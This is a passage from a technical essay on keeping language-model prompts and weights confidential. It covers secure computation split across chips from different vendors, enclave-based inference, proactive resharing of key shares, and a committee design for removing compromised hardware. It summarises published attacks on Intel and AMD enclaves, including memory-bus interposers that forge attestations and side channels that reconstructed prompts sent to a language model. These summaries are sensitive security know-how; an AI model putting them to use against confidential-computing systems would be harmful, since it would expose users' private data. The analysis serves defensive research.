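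A setup with a dealer needs at least three vendors, one for the dealer and one for each of the two computing machines. Any two of the three machines could recover the prompt, because the computing machines could combine their shares, or either one could combine its share with the dealer's data. If each machine depends on a single vendor and each vendor fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance of a leak is 0.028, the same as for a key split 2-of-3.

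| Design | Chance that the prompt leaks | Chance of an undetected false answer |
|---|---|---|
| One server, chips from two vendors | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Two servers compared, chips from four vendors | 0.344 | 0.036 |
| MPC on two servers with a dealer, one vendor each | 0.028 | 0.271 in a basic protocol |

The chance of a leak in the MPC row is harder to achieve than it looks. If the processors and accelerators in the three machines came from six different vendors, the chance would rise to 0.095. If both computing machines used NVIDIA GPUs, it would be at least 0.1, because NVIDIA alone could see both shares.

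The chance of a false answer is high because basic protocols protect only against "semi-honest" machines, which follow the protocol but try to learn secrets from what they see. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) covers 62 systems for running language models and similar networks on hidden data. Of these, 55 assume semi-honest machines and only 4 allow for machines that break the rules.

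A chip with a backdoor may not follow the protocol. If the first machine in the example adds 1 to its final share, the answer becomes 13 and nobody notices. In some protocols, a cheating machine can also learn secrets by changing a message and observing how the others respond. Running each party in an enclave helps against a dishonest operator, but not against the vendor that made the enclave. Withstanding malicious vendors therefore requires a protocol that detects cheating. Such protocols exist but take more work.

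### Why the nonlinear steps are slow

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplication and addition, which MPC handles reasonably well. Nonlinear steps come between the multiplications. One, softmax, turns scores into proportions that add up to 1. Others suppress small or negative values or rescale a whole layer's numbers. These steps need comparisons, exponentials and divisions, and the machines can't simply apply these operations to each share and add the results.

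Even checking whether a number is negative is difficult, because neither machine can tell the sign of x from its own share. Modulo 17, the numbers from 9 to 16 can stand for −8 to −1. In the example, x is 3, but its shares are 11 and 9, which would both stand for negative numbers. In some protocols, the machines work through the number bit by bit and exchange messages along the way. Others replace the function with a polynomial, which uses only addition and multiplication but can make the model less accurate.

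Ordinary multiplication also creates a nonlinear step. MPC systems usually store fractions as whole numbers, so 1.5 might become 15 and 2.5 become 25. Their product, 375, counts hundredths instead of tenths, so the machines have to drop the last digit before continuing. Dropping it from each share separately can give the wrong result, because the shares may have wrapped around the modulus.

The fastest recent systems let the dealer do much of this work in advance. Suppose x is 3, and the dealer picks a random mask of 6 and gives the machines shares of it. The machines add these to their shares of x and reveal the total, 9. This doesn't expose x because they don't know the mask. The dealer has already prepared a table with a row for each of the 17 possible totals. Each row contains the answer for that total minus 6, split into two random shares, and each machine has one column. Both machines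 look up row 9 and get shares of the answer for x = 3.

Real systems use numbers far too large for such tables. A technique called function secret sharing compresses each column into a shorter key. The keys work only once, so the dealer must make new ones each time the model runs.

### How fast MPC runs

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) presents one of the fastest published systems of this kind. The software combines the comparisons needed for each nonlinear step into one operation and fetches the step's constants in another. It took 10.6 seconds to process 64 tokens once with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, while the earlier system SIGMA took 12.5 seconds on the same hardware.

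On top of the 10.6 seconds, the dealer took 6.6 seconds to generate 160 gigabytes of keys, and delivering them at one gigabyte per second would take up to 160 seconds. Repeating the whole process for each token of a 100-token answer would use 16 terabytes of keys, though reusing earlier results would reduce this.

The table compares FuseFSS with PUMA, a 2023 system that Das and colleagues include in their audit, and with two of the TEE measurements.

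| Model and method | Hardware | Network | Speed | Who could expose the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) in TEEs | Intel processors, four NVIDIA B200s | Within one server | 1.5% slower than unprotected | Intel or NVIDIA |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) in TEEs | Intel processor | Within one server | 4–7% slower than unprotected | Intel |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with FuseFSS | Two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000s, AMD processors | Local connection | 10.6 seconds per 64-token pass | Both servers together, or the dealer with either |
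| Llama (7 billion) with PUMA | Three servers | 20 gigabits per second, local | 164 seconds per token | Any two servers |

The last column assumes that all the MPC machines follow the protocol. By default, FuseFSS treats the model's weights as public, so it protects prompts but not a developer's secret weights. Of the 62 systems in the audit, 49 protect both prompts and weights, though even these may reveal the length of the prompt and answer.

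Other cryptographic methods are no faster. BumbleBee (2025), which uses two machines and no dealer, took 832 seconds per token on ordinary processors. NEXUS (2025) uses homomorphic encryption, which lets one machine compute on encrypted data without the key and so, in principle, removes the need for a second vendor. NEXUS took 52 seconds per token on four NVIDIA A100s when it processed 32 requests at once, and Das and colleagues estimate about 28 minutes per token for a single request.

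These figures show the rough scale of the overhead, but they aren't a ranking of the systems. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems in their audit and found only one whose published results were directly comparable. The other pairs differed in their assumptions about attackers, how they changed the model, or what they included in the running time.

Distance between the machines adds a further delay. Ma and colleagues used FuseFSS to run BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters, in 1.15 seconds. They projected that the same run would take 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds on a wide-area network with a 4-millisecond round trip. The formula behind these projections implies about 1,100 rounds of messages per run. If the machines were in distant data centres with a 40-millisecond round trip, waiting for messages alone would take about 45 seconds. Putting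 both machines in one building avoids most of this delay, but then they may share an operator.

Adding vendors also slows running a model more than it slows decrypting with a split key. Myst took about the same time to decrypt with ten chips as with one. In *Federated Inference* (2026), running a small neural network under MPC took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 268 with five, even without network delay.

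Large models are still too slow for conversation with these methods. The largest conventional model in Das and colleagues' audit has 13 billion parameters, a record that dates from 2024. They project that SIGMA's method would take about 115 seconds per token with a 70-billion-parameter model and 384 seconds with a 405-billion-parameter one. Without protection, the 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. With SIGMA's method, it would also need 1.4 terabytes of keys, which would take about 20 minutes to transfer over a fast local network. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, put the general overhead of MPC and homomorphic encryption at 100 to 10,000 times.

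MPC is more practical for small models and short tasks. FuseFSS ran BERT-large on 128 tokens in 3 seconds, with almost no change in accuracy on standard tests. A hospital could use a model of that size to sort confidential letters overnight, and the extra protection may well justify the slower processing.

No one has yet tested any of this as a defence against chip vendors. Ma and colleagues used NVIDIA GPUs for both parties, so NVIDIA had access to both shares. The audit records how many parties each system has and how they may misbehave, but not who made their chips. *TeeDAO* (2026), a design for managing different types of TEE together, does cite research on MPC among people who trust different TEEs.

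Chips from different vendors should be able to run MPC together. MPC systems generally compute with integers modulo a power of two, and every correctly working chip gets the same result from that arithmetic, so the rounding differences that complicate replicated inference don't arise. Someone would still have to write fast software for each vendor's accelerator.

### Sending disguised work to an accelerator

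Several faster designs keep the secrets in a processor's enclave and send disguised computations to an untrusted GPU. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used by Slalom, an early example. For a linear step f, such as multiplying by a matrix of weights, f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). The enclave can therefore add a random mask r to hide x, then subtract f(r) from the GPU's result to recover f(x).

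Suppose the weight is 6, the secret is 3 and the mask is 5, again modulo 17. The enclave sends the GPU only the masked value, 3 + 5 = 8, which hides the secret from the GPU. The GPU multiplies this by 6 and returns 48, which is 14 modulo 17. The enclave has already calculated 6 × 5 = 30, which is 13 modulo 17. It subtracts 13 from 14 and gets 1, which is 6 × 3 modulo 17.

The enclave needs a new mask r for each input x, and calculating f(r) takes as much work as calculating f(x), so masking saves time only if the enclave can calculate f(r) in advance. Data also has to return to the enclave for each nonlinear step, and a language model has many of them. *SecureInfer* (2025), which divides a language model between an Intel SGX enclave and a GPU, took about twice as long as the GPU alone and generated 8.4 tokens per second, which is far faster than MPC.

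Slalom's masks hide the prompt but leave the weights visible to the GPU. SOTER, a later design, multiplies the weights by a secret number before sending them. This gives weak protection, because anyone who sees the result knows all the weights up to one common factor. Other designs shuffle the weights or give the GPU only some of the layers. Das and colleagues report that researchers in 2026 recovered weights from shuffled models and reconstructed users' inputs from the data passed between the parts of a split model.

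Yu and colleagues avoid the constant traffic by altering the prompt. An enclave on the user's machine replaces sensitive words with similar ones, chosen with some randomness, and sends the result to the server's GPUs. The method added 29% to the running time of Llama 2 7B and 38% to that of Llama 3 8B, compared with an unprotected version divided between the same machines. It also reduced accuracy. In one test, a smaller model's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 90.5% to between 82.7% and 84.5%, depending on the strength of the privacy setting.

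Much of the original prompt still reaches the GPU. The system treats the rarest 20% of words as sensitive and, by default, makes other words candidates for replacement only 30% of the time. Common words can be revealing together, as in a question about leaving a violent husband. *SpliTEE* (2026) also combines an enclave with random noise, and under its threat model the provider can see whatever reaches the GPU.

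All these designs reduce the need to trust the accelerator's vendor, but they still depend on the processor's vendor because its enclave holds the plaintext. Even perfectly disguising the data sent to the accelerator would only lower the chance of exposure from 0.19 to 0.1. MPC is slower because it has no such enclave.

### What deployed services do

Confidential computing is already in commercial use. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% said their organisations used it in production and another 57% were testing it. Allen and colleagues list several services that offer confidential AI inference, including NEAR AI, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil, Chutes and a preview from Microsoft Azure. The model usually runs in plaintext inside attested hardware.

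A search of surveys and research papers found no deployed AI service that splits the model's computation across chips from competing vendors, or that requires several vendors' chips to release its key. The search didn't cover every company's technical documentation, so one could exist. Pairing an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU or letting customers choose between Intel and AMD servers doesn't count as either arrangement.

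## Replacing compromised hardware without exposing the secret

The key to a model's weights may have to stay secret for years, which gives an attacker time to collect its shares one by one. Suppose a developer splits the key 2-of-3 among Intel, AMD and Amazon chips. This year, the attacker exploits a flaw in Intel's chips and copies one share. Intel fixes the flaw. Next year, the attacker exploits a flaw in AMD's chips, copies a second share and rebuilds the key, even though the two vendors' chips were never vulnerable at the same time.

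Cryptographers call this a mobile attacker. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues pointed out in *Proactive secret sharing* (1995) that ordinary secret sharing is safe only if the attacker compromises no more shareholders than the threshold allows over the secret's entire life. They proposed resharing, in which the shareholders periodically replace their shares without changing the secret.

As an invented example of how much resharing can help, suppose an attacker has a 0.1 chance of breaking each vendor's chips in any one year, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance of breaking a particular vendor's chips at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, and the chance of collecting at least two of the three shares is 0.37. If the chips reshare every year and the attacker loses access before each resharing, the attacker must break two vendors' chips in the same year, and the five-year risk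 drops to 0.13. Monthly resharing would reduce it to about 0.014, but only if someone also ended every break within a month, because an attacker still inside a chip can copy its new share.

### New shares for an old secret

In the earlier example, the secret was 7, the line was 7 + 5x modulo 17, and the three chips held 12, 0 and 5. To reshare, each chip picks a random line that equals 0 at x = 0 and sends every chip the line's value at the recipient's point. Each chip adds the values it receives to its old share, then deletes the old share.

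| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| From chip 1, which picked 3x | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| From chip 2, which picked x | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| From chip 3, which picked 4x | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| New share (modulo 17) | 3 | 16 | 12 |

The three random lines add up to 8x, so the new shares lie on 7 + 13x. The value at zero is still 7, and chips 1 and 2 can recover it as before by computing 2 × 3 − 16 = −10, which is 7 modulo 17.

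An attacker who stole chip 1's old share and later steals chip 2's new one gets 2 × 12 − 16 = 8, which is the wrong answer. The attacker doesn't know the slope that the chips added, so every secret remains equally possible, just as with a single share. With a higher threshold, the chips add random polynomials of degree t whose value at zero is zero.

A malicious chip could ruin the secret by using a line that doesn't pass through zero. If chip 3 used 1 + 4x, the secret would become 8 and the key would stop working. The chips can prevent this with the elliptic curve from earlier. Chip 3 publishes 4·G, which hides the slope. If chip 3 used the correct line, 4x, chip 2 receives 8 and can confirm that 8·G = 2 × (4·G). If chip 3 used 1 + 4x instead, chip 2 would receive 9 and the check would fail.

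An attacker inside chip 1 during the exchange sees both its old share and its new one, so the compromise counts in both periods. The group should therefore exclude any chip it knows to be compromised before resharing. The chips must also delete their old shares, which requires protection against an attacker restoring earlier memory, as in Signal's system.

*Pivot* (2026), a paper on long-lived key services, sets out a slightly different calculation for replacing a chip. Suppose chip 3 must be replaced. Chips 1 and 2 multiply their shares by the usual 2 and −1, which gives 6 and 1 modulo 17. These add up to the secret, 7, but neither chip reveals its number. Chip 1 splits its 6 among the new group using the line 6 + 2x, and chip 2 splits its 1 using 1 + 9x. Each new member adds the pieces it receives to get a share on 7 + 11x, so no machine ever computes 7. The new group can also have a different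 size or threshold.

Generating a new key would be simpler, but it would change the public key. With resharing, the developer can leave the encrypted weights and the encrypted key where they are.

### When it is too late to reshare

Resharing can't help if the attacker already has enough shares to meet the threshold. Someone who holds the old shares 12 and 0 can compute the secret, 7, and resharing doesn't change it. The developer has to generate a new key, as they would if the original had come from an untrustworthy chip, and the new key may come too late to protect the current weights.

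Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its transactions confidential, had this problem in an extreme form. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* examined it as one of two Intel SGX deployments to test how well Intel's updates protect real users. Every validating node held a full copy of one master seed inside its enclave. Registering a node cost less than a dollar, and the researchers extracted the seed from a node that had a vulnerable processor. Keys derived from that seed could decrypt any transaction on the network. The operators froze new registrations and later restricted which processors could join, but neither step could re-encrypt the transactions already on the blockchain.

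Stealing a share usually leaves no trace, so a developer may never learn whether an attacker collected enough shares to reconstruct the key. A cautious developer would change the key whenever two vendors are found to have had exploitable flaws between the same two resharings.

### A committee that votes on its own members

Someone also has to decide when to remove a chip. In Signal's system, users' phones move their secrets to new servers, but no user's phone can do this for the key to a model's weights. If one administrator chose the key holders, anyone who took over the administrator's account could choose machines they had already compromised. *TeeDAO* lets the key holders decide, as a committee of enclaves on different kinds of hardware.

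The committee has n = 3t + 1 members, of which at most t are assumed to be compromised at any time. A decision needs 2t + 1 votes. With four members, t is 1 and a proposal needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one honest member belongs to both and will not approve contradictory proposals. If one member stops responding, the other three can still decide.

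The committee replaces compromised hardware as follows:

1. Each enclave produces an attestation that covers its software, its type of TEE and its processor's security version. It also downloads the vendors' signed revocation lists, which identify versions with known flaws. The host could withhold these lists, so the committee can suspend a member whose evidence is too old.
2. The committee's current leader compares the members with the lists and names suspects. Any member can also accuse another by submitting signed messages that prove it broke the protocol. A member that makes a false accusation becomes a suspect itself.
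3. The leader proposes removing the suspects and attaches the evidence. Every member checks the evidence against its own stored copies of the vendors' root certificates before voting. If the evidence doesn't support the proposal, honest members reject it and a new leader takes over.
4. Once a removal passes, the remaining members reshare the stored secrets. Users who send requests in the meantime receive a code telling them to try again.
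5. The operator can patch a removed machine and apply for readmission. The members check its new attestation and vote. If they accept it, they each send a contribution from which it computes its own share, and nobody reconstructs the secret.
6. The committee returns to normal service, including MPC on the shares.

The MPC protocol detects cheating, unlike most of the language-model protocols that Das and colleagues audited. If a member sends inconsistent data, the computation stops and the other members can use the cheater's signed messages to accuse it. Members also sign each result together with its position in a shared log. If a vendor later reveals a flaw, auditors can find every result that the committee produced while an affected machine was a member.

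A small committee needs to replace a removed member quickly. Removing one of four members leaves three, and three can't reach reliable agreement if one of them is dishonest. A developer with one machine from each of four vendors would therefore want a spare from a fifth.

### Speed of the prototype

TeeDAO presents a prototype for Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, a TEE from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon, and compares it with two systems running on ordinary servers without enclaves. HotStuff keeps identical copies of the data on several machines, all of which can read it. COBRA splits the data into shares and can reshare them.

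| System | Writes per second, 4 nodes | Writes per second, 61 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| HotStuff | 81,000 | 12,000 |
| COBRA | 9,000 | about 1,300 |
| TeeDAO on Intel TDX | about 44,000 | about 2,400 |

The paper's headline result is that TeeDAO achieved up to 1.8 times COBRA's throughput with 61 nodes. With four nodes, it achieved almost five times COBRA's throughput, and a committee of chip vendors would be much closer to that size. Much of the gain comes from building on HotStuff, which reaches agreement more simply than the software under COBRA. TeeDAO's write speed was about half of HotStuff's with four nodes and a fifth with 61.

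All nodes in that comparison used the same type of TEE. In a separate test, a four-node committee with one SGX, one CSV and two TDX machines handled 25,100 writes per second, while four TDX machines handled 36,100. The slower machines limit the whole committee's throughput because every member takes part in voting and resharing.

With four TDX nodes, TeeDAO took 2.4 seconds to remove a member and reshare 1,000 stored values, while COBRA took 4.9 seconds. With 31 nodes, TeeDAO took 36 seconds and COBRA took 32. A mixed committee of seven took 5.5 seconds to remove a member and 2.6 seconds to bring one back. The machines shared a very fast local network, so a committee spread across several clouds would take longer, but even a minute would be acceptable for an operation performed a few times a year.

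Resharing takes more work as the committee grows, partly because members send values to one another. If each member sends one message to every other, four members exchange 12 messages and 61 exchange 3,660. *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication*, by Falk, Noble and Rabin, presents schemes in which each member's traffic stays constant as the group grows. A committee of four or five vendors has little need for these schemes.

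TeeDAO added less than 10% to the running time of ordinary MPC for most tasks, and up to 18% for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. If ordinary MPC made a task 1,000 times slower than unprotected computation, TeeDAO could make it 1,180 times slower. The tests included a small neural network but no language model, so they don't show that private inference on a large model has become any more practical. They suggest that a service that can already tolerate MPC's slowdown could add voting and resharing with a relatively small further slowdown.

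### Why the committee needs four vendors

TeeDAO's security proofs assume that flaws in different TEE implementations are unrelated, and that no single flaw compromises more than t committee members. If a single flaw can compromise all of a vendor's chips, no vendor may supply more than t members. Three vendors could supply at most 3t members, one short of the 3t + 1 that the committee needs, so a committee of any size needs at least four vendors. A committee of four needs one machine from each, and a committee of seven could have two machines from each of three vendors and one from the fourth.

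The prototype's three types of TEE come from only two vendors, because Intel makes both SGX and TDX. Even counting SGX and TDX separately, the mixed committees break the limit. The committee of four has two TDX machines and t = 1, and the committee of seven has three and t = 2. A flaw in TDX alone would therefore expose t + 1 shares in either committee, enough to recover every stored secret. The honest members couldn't vote the TDX machines out, because the committee of four has only two other members and needs three votes, and the committee of seven has four others and needs five.

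The problem is worse when machines are counted by vendor. Intel supplies three of the four machines in one mixed committee and five of the seven in the other, so a compromised Intel would have enough votes to approve any proposal by itself. SGX and TDX have also shared flaws in practice. The table of affected processors in Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists a 2024 flaw in the chips' power reporting that required updates for both on the same server processors. The mixed committees are a fair test of speed, but they lack the protection that the proofs assume.

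A real deployment could combine Intel, AMD, Hygon and Amazon's Nitro, if the Nitro servers didn't use Intel or AMD processors. Even then, one attack technique can work against several vendors, as The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports.

Adding a fourth vendor makes the key more likely to leak. If an attacker has a 0.1 chance of breaking each vendor between two resharings, a 2-of-3 key leaks with probability 0.028. With four vendors and t = 1, any two of the four shares are enough to recover the key, and the probability rises to 0.052. In return, the committee can replace its members without a trusted administrator. A developer who trusts its own administrators could reasonably stay with three vendors and let those administrators decide on removals.

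### From discovery to removal

The committee can remove a compromised machine in seconds, but it may take years to learn that the machine is compromised. Attestation doesn't reveal unknown flaws, and a chip can leak its share while still following the protocol. TeeDAO assumes that flaws eventually become known through the vendors. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a vendor that planted a backdoor has no reason to put it on its own revocation list. To cover that case, the committee would need to accept evidence from outsiders, such as a researcher's demonstration, and someone would have to write a rule for judging it.

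The wait can continue after Intel announces a flaw. Intel publishes new verification data with the announcement so that verifiers can recognise machines without the fix, but they get it that day only if they ask for the "early" version. By default, they get it 12 months later. Intel announced several TDX flaws on 10 February 2026, so a verifier with default settings won't receive the corresponding data until 10 February 2027.

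The gap used to be much shorter, at six to eight weeks according to an older Intel guide. Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software, says it grew to six months for an update in March 2024 and 12 months for one that November. An operator could therefore leave a known vulnerability unpatched for a year without the customer being able to tell. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a forum post by the Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel, explains the policy as a way to give customers more choice. Verifiers can now also request the data for any particular update in between.

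Operators need some time because, although they can install some fixes while the machine is running, others require new start-up firmware from the server's manufacturer and a full restart. Still, a 12-month default seems far too long for key holders facing a mobile attacker. If the attacker breaks Intel's chips in January and AMD's in October, a committee keeps its secret if it removes the Intel machines and reshares in June, but loses it if it waits for the 12-month default.

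Key holders also have to refresh their lists of revoked keys. After a research project called TEE.fail used a genuine Intel key to produce fake attestations, Intel updated its lists in November 2025 and told verifiers to download them again. Intel warned that the checking tool supplied with the researchers' software would keep accepting the fakes because it used a saved copy of the old list.

Readmission is riskiest when the original flaw affected attestation. *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's enclaves that lets a malicious host read and change their memory or forge valid attestations. Before the committee readmits an affected machine, it needs evidence that the patched machine signs with a key the attacker couldn't have obtained before the patch. Changing the signing key with each firmware update helps, but an attacker who has extracted the secret from which the chip derives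 those keys can presumably derive the new ones too. Intel notes that nobody can change a processor's circuits or built-in keys after manufacture, so if an attacker has extracted that secret, the committee should replace the chip and refuse any attestation from the old one.

A committee that uses the early data and immediately removes unpatched machines could lose too many members at once to make decisions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories covering over 200 flaws in November 2026. These included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and some of the fixes were still pending or unavailable. Many of the AMD flaws were in graphics products and wouldn't affect an enclave. But if both companies disclosed a serious TEE flaw on the same day, a four-vendor committee would have only two eligible members left, one fewer than it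 needs to make a decision. A grace period would keep the service running, but it would leave two vulnerable chips in place with enough shares to recover the key.

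## Flaws that reach several vendors at once

The 0.001 chance of a leak from a key split 3-of-3 is correct only if breaking one vendor's chips doesn't make the others' easier to break. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published some attacks that worked against a single company's chips and others that worked against both Intel's and AMD's.

| Attack | Products reached | Access required | Result | Vendors' response |
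|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mior (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, and a plug-in device | Reads and changes enclave memory, forges attestations | AMD listed a first fix in August and planned another for December |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Reads secrets from an enclave | AMD listed a first fix in August and planned another for November |
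| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, indirectly NVIDIA | Physical access and control of the operating system | Extracts keys, forges Intel attestations | Intel and AMD call physical attacks out of scope |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and control of the host's software and start-up firmware | Corrupts enclave memory; on TDX, also reads it and forges attestations | Researchers coordinated disclosure with both companies, which already excluded physical attacks |

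### Attacks that stopped at AMD

Mior is a software attack, and AMD's threat model assumes that the hypervisor and start-up firmware may be hostile. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), researchers accessed an enclave's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They tested one recent AMD processor and suspect that the two previous generations are also vulnerable.

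Skyfall recovers data left behind inside the processor. The researchers used it to obtain a disk-encryption key from a test enclave. They altered the enclave's software to make this easier, but they say a real attacker could succeed without the change. *SKYFALL* also reports that the attack exposed decrypted copies of AMD's microcode patches.

Mior is at least the third recent attack on how AMD's chips set up their protections at start-up, after RMPocalypse and Fabricked, which some of the same researchers published. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked succeeded every time and didn't require physical access. AMD fixed the flaw Fabricked used, but Mior exploits a different one and works with or without the fix.

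For this part of start-up, Intel supplies signed software for each type of motherboard, while AMD lets the board's maker choose many of the settings and then checks them. AMD's repeated failures here are a good reason to give it a higher probability of failing, but they don't suggest that Intel will fail at the same time.

Separately, Google reviewed Intel's TDX software in 2025 and found several vulnerabilities. Intel fixed them all before Google published the review, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers.

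### Attacks that worked on Intel and AMD

*TEE.fail* uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built one from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They used it to extract an Intel signing key from a fully updated machine, and could then forge attestations for both SGX and TDX. On AMD's chips, they extracted a signing key belonging to a program inside an enclave.

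The DDRop attack goes further because its device interferes with the memory. The device's parts cost $159, not counting labour and development (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). An attacker needs physical access to the server once, for a few minutes, and can do the rest through software. On Intel TDX, the researchers read another enclave's memory and made a malicious enclave pass attestation as a trusted one. An optional TDX mode with stronger memory checks prevented the reading but not the forgery. On AMD, they report interference with protected virtual machines but no forged attestations.

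An earlier attack called Battering RAM used the same approach on older memory and affected both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop it, warned that data-centre maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace.

The chipmakers don't regard such attacks as failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), takes the same position. AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025, it released fixes for a firmware flaw that requires physical access to exploit. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the fixes as an extra layer of defence.

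*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to resist. For confidential AI, Schneier's argument is stronger than the vendors', because the product's main promise is to keep data from whoever runs the machine, and that party can open the case. A customer who accepts the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks has to trust the data centre's staff and everyone who handled the server on its way there.

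Vendors can share a weakness that attackers can exploit without physical access. In 2026, researchers published TDXRay, which lets a malicious host infer an Intel enclave's data from its use of shared parts of the processor. They used it to reconstruct prompts that users had sent to a language model. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says software inside the enclave can prevent such leaks if its programmers follow Intel's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* says the paper reveals no new vulnerabilities in AMD products, because the techniques fall within behaviour that AMD already documents as out of scope, but this doesn't rule out similar leaks from AMD's enclaves.

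### The shared design choice

Intel and AMD protect server memory with similar encryption, and both left out two protections.

The first flaw is that the memory encryption in these chips is deterministic, so if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is identical. Encryption software normally adds randomness to prevent this. TEE.fail depends on this determinism, which lets someone watching the memory see when values repeat and sometimes work out what they are without breaking the cipher.

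DDRop exploits a lack of freshness, the guarantee that the processor reads the latest data written to an address. Without it, old encrypted data still decrypts correctly, and the processor can't detect that the data is out of date. Intel (2025) acknowledges that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities".

Both companies had a good reason for the omission. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers had stronger memory protection, but according to Chuang and colleagues it covered at most 512 MB, while a server needs up to 1 TB. If a processor keeps an 8-byte version number for every 64-byte block of memory, the version numbers take up 64 MB for 512 MB of memory and 128 GB for 1 TB. The processor also has to protect and consult them. Cleverer schemes need less space, but they still slow down the memory.

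Intel and AMD faced the same demand from cloud customers and gave up the same protections to meet it. Wilke's doctoral thesis on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP describes this as a trend in the current generation of enclaves. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors, so reversing the trend will require new chips and take years.

### How a broken Intel attestation undermines NVIDIA's

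Chuang and colleagues also defeated NVIDIA's attestation without an NVIDIA key. They took a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer and presented it alongside a forged Intel attestation, as if both had come from one machine. The checks passed, and they ran AI workloads with no hardware protection.

This worked because the GPU attests only to itself and relies on the processor's enclave to link its attestation to the right machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers calling this enclave the "trust anchor" for NVIDIA's confidential computing. A forged AMD attestation, like those Mior produces, should have the same effect.

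### Adding shared failures to the calculation

Let q be the probability of a failure that compromises every vendor at once, p the probability that each vendor fails separately, and k the number of vendors that must fail before the key leaks, when all their shares are needed. The probability of a leak is then

q + (1 − q)pᵏ.

With q = 0.02, p = 0.1 and k = 3, this is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021. That is 21 times the 0.001 that independence would give.

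| How the key is held | Chance of a leak with independent failures | Chance of a leak with q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, on one vendor's chip | 0.1 | 0.118 |
| Split 2-of-3 | 0.028 | 0.047 |
| Split 3-of-3 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Split 4-of-4 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |

Splitting the key is still worthwhile, since a 3-of-3 split makes a leak almost six times less likely than leaving the key on one chip. But a fourth vendor adds almost no protection, because no number of vendors can bring the risk below q. The case for 3-of-3 over 2-of-3 is also much weaker, because 3-of-3 is now only about twice as safe, instead of 28 times, and still leads to almost 11 days of outages a year under the earlier assumptions.

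Requiring all three shares helps more if the shared failure reaches only two of the three vendors. TEE.fail and DDRop affected Intel's and AMD's processors, and neither research team lists Amazon's Nitro among the products it attacked. Suppose Intel and AMD fail together with probability 0.02, while the third vendor still fails independently with probability 0.1. A 2-of-3 key still leaks with probability 0.047, because the shared failure gives the attacker two shares at once. A 3-of-3 key leaks with probability 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.003. A developer who expects flaws shared by Intel and AMD therefore has a strong reason to require the third share.

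The value of 0.02 is invented, and the published attacks don't provide a real one. Even with a flaw that affects two vendors, an attacker still has to reach the machines. To steal shares from enclaves in three clouds with a device like DDRop's, someone would have to get into three companies' data centres. The value may be too high for an attacker who can't get into any of them, and is probably too low for a government that can send technicians into all three.

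Unless the key holders pin approved chips, forging attestations requires much less access, because an attacker can extract a signing key from a server at home. Chuang and colleagues recommend both pinning and proof that a server is in a secure location. They report that several blockchain projects are adopting these checks.

### Suppliers, code and algorithms in common

Vendors can also fail together because they share suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures AMD's server processors and NVIDIA's GPUs, while Intel makes most of its own server chips. Someone inside a shared factory could try to alter both products, which is why Myst's security estimate counts foundries. The saboteur would have to understand two very different designs, though, and no such attack on commercial server chips is publicly known.

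Licensed designs are a more immediate concern. Hygon's first server processors used AMD's Zen design, which AMD had licensed to a joint venture in 2016. Later generations may have diverged, but a developer adding Hygon to a committee that already includes Intel, AMD and Amazon shouldn't count it as independent of AMD without evidence that the parts protecting enclaves no longer derive from the same design.

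Almost all server memory comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, whichever company makes the processor. *Phoenix* (Meyer, Jattke and colleagues, 2026) found weaknesses in current memory chips' protections against Rowhammer. In this attack, heavy use of one part of the memory changes bits in another. A changed bit in an enclave's encrypted memory would usually scramble the data without revealing it, so Rowhammer is more likely to cause simultaneous outages than simultaneous leaks.

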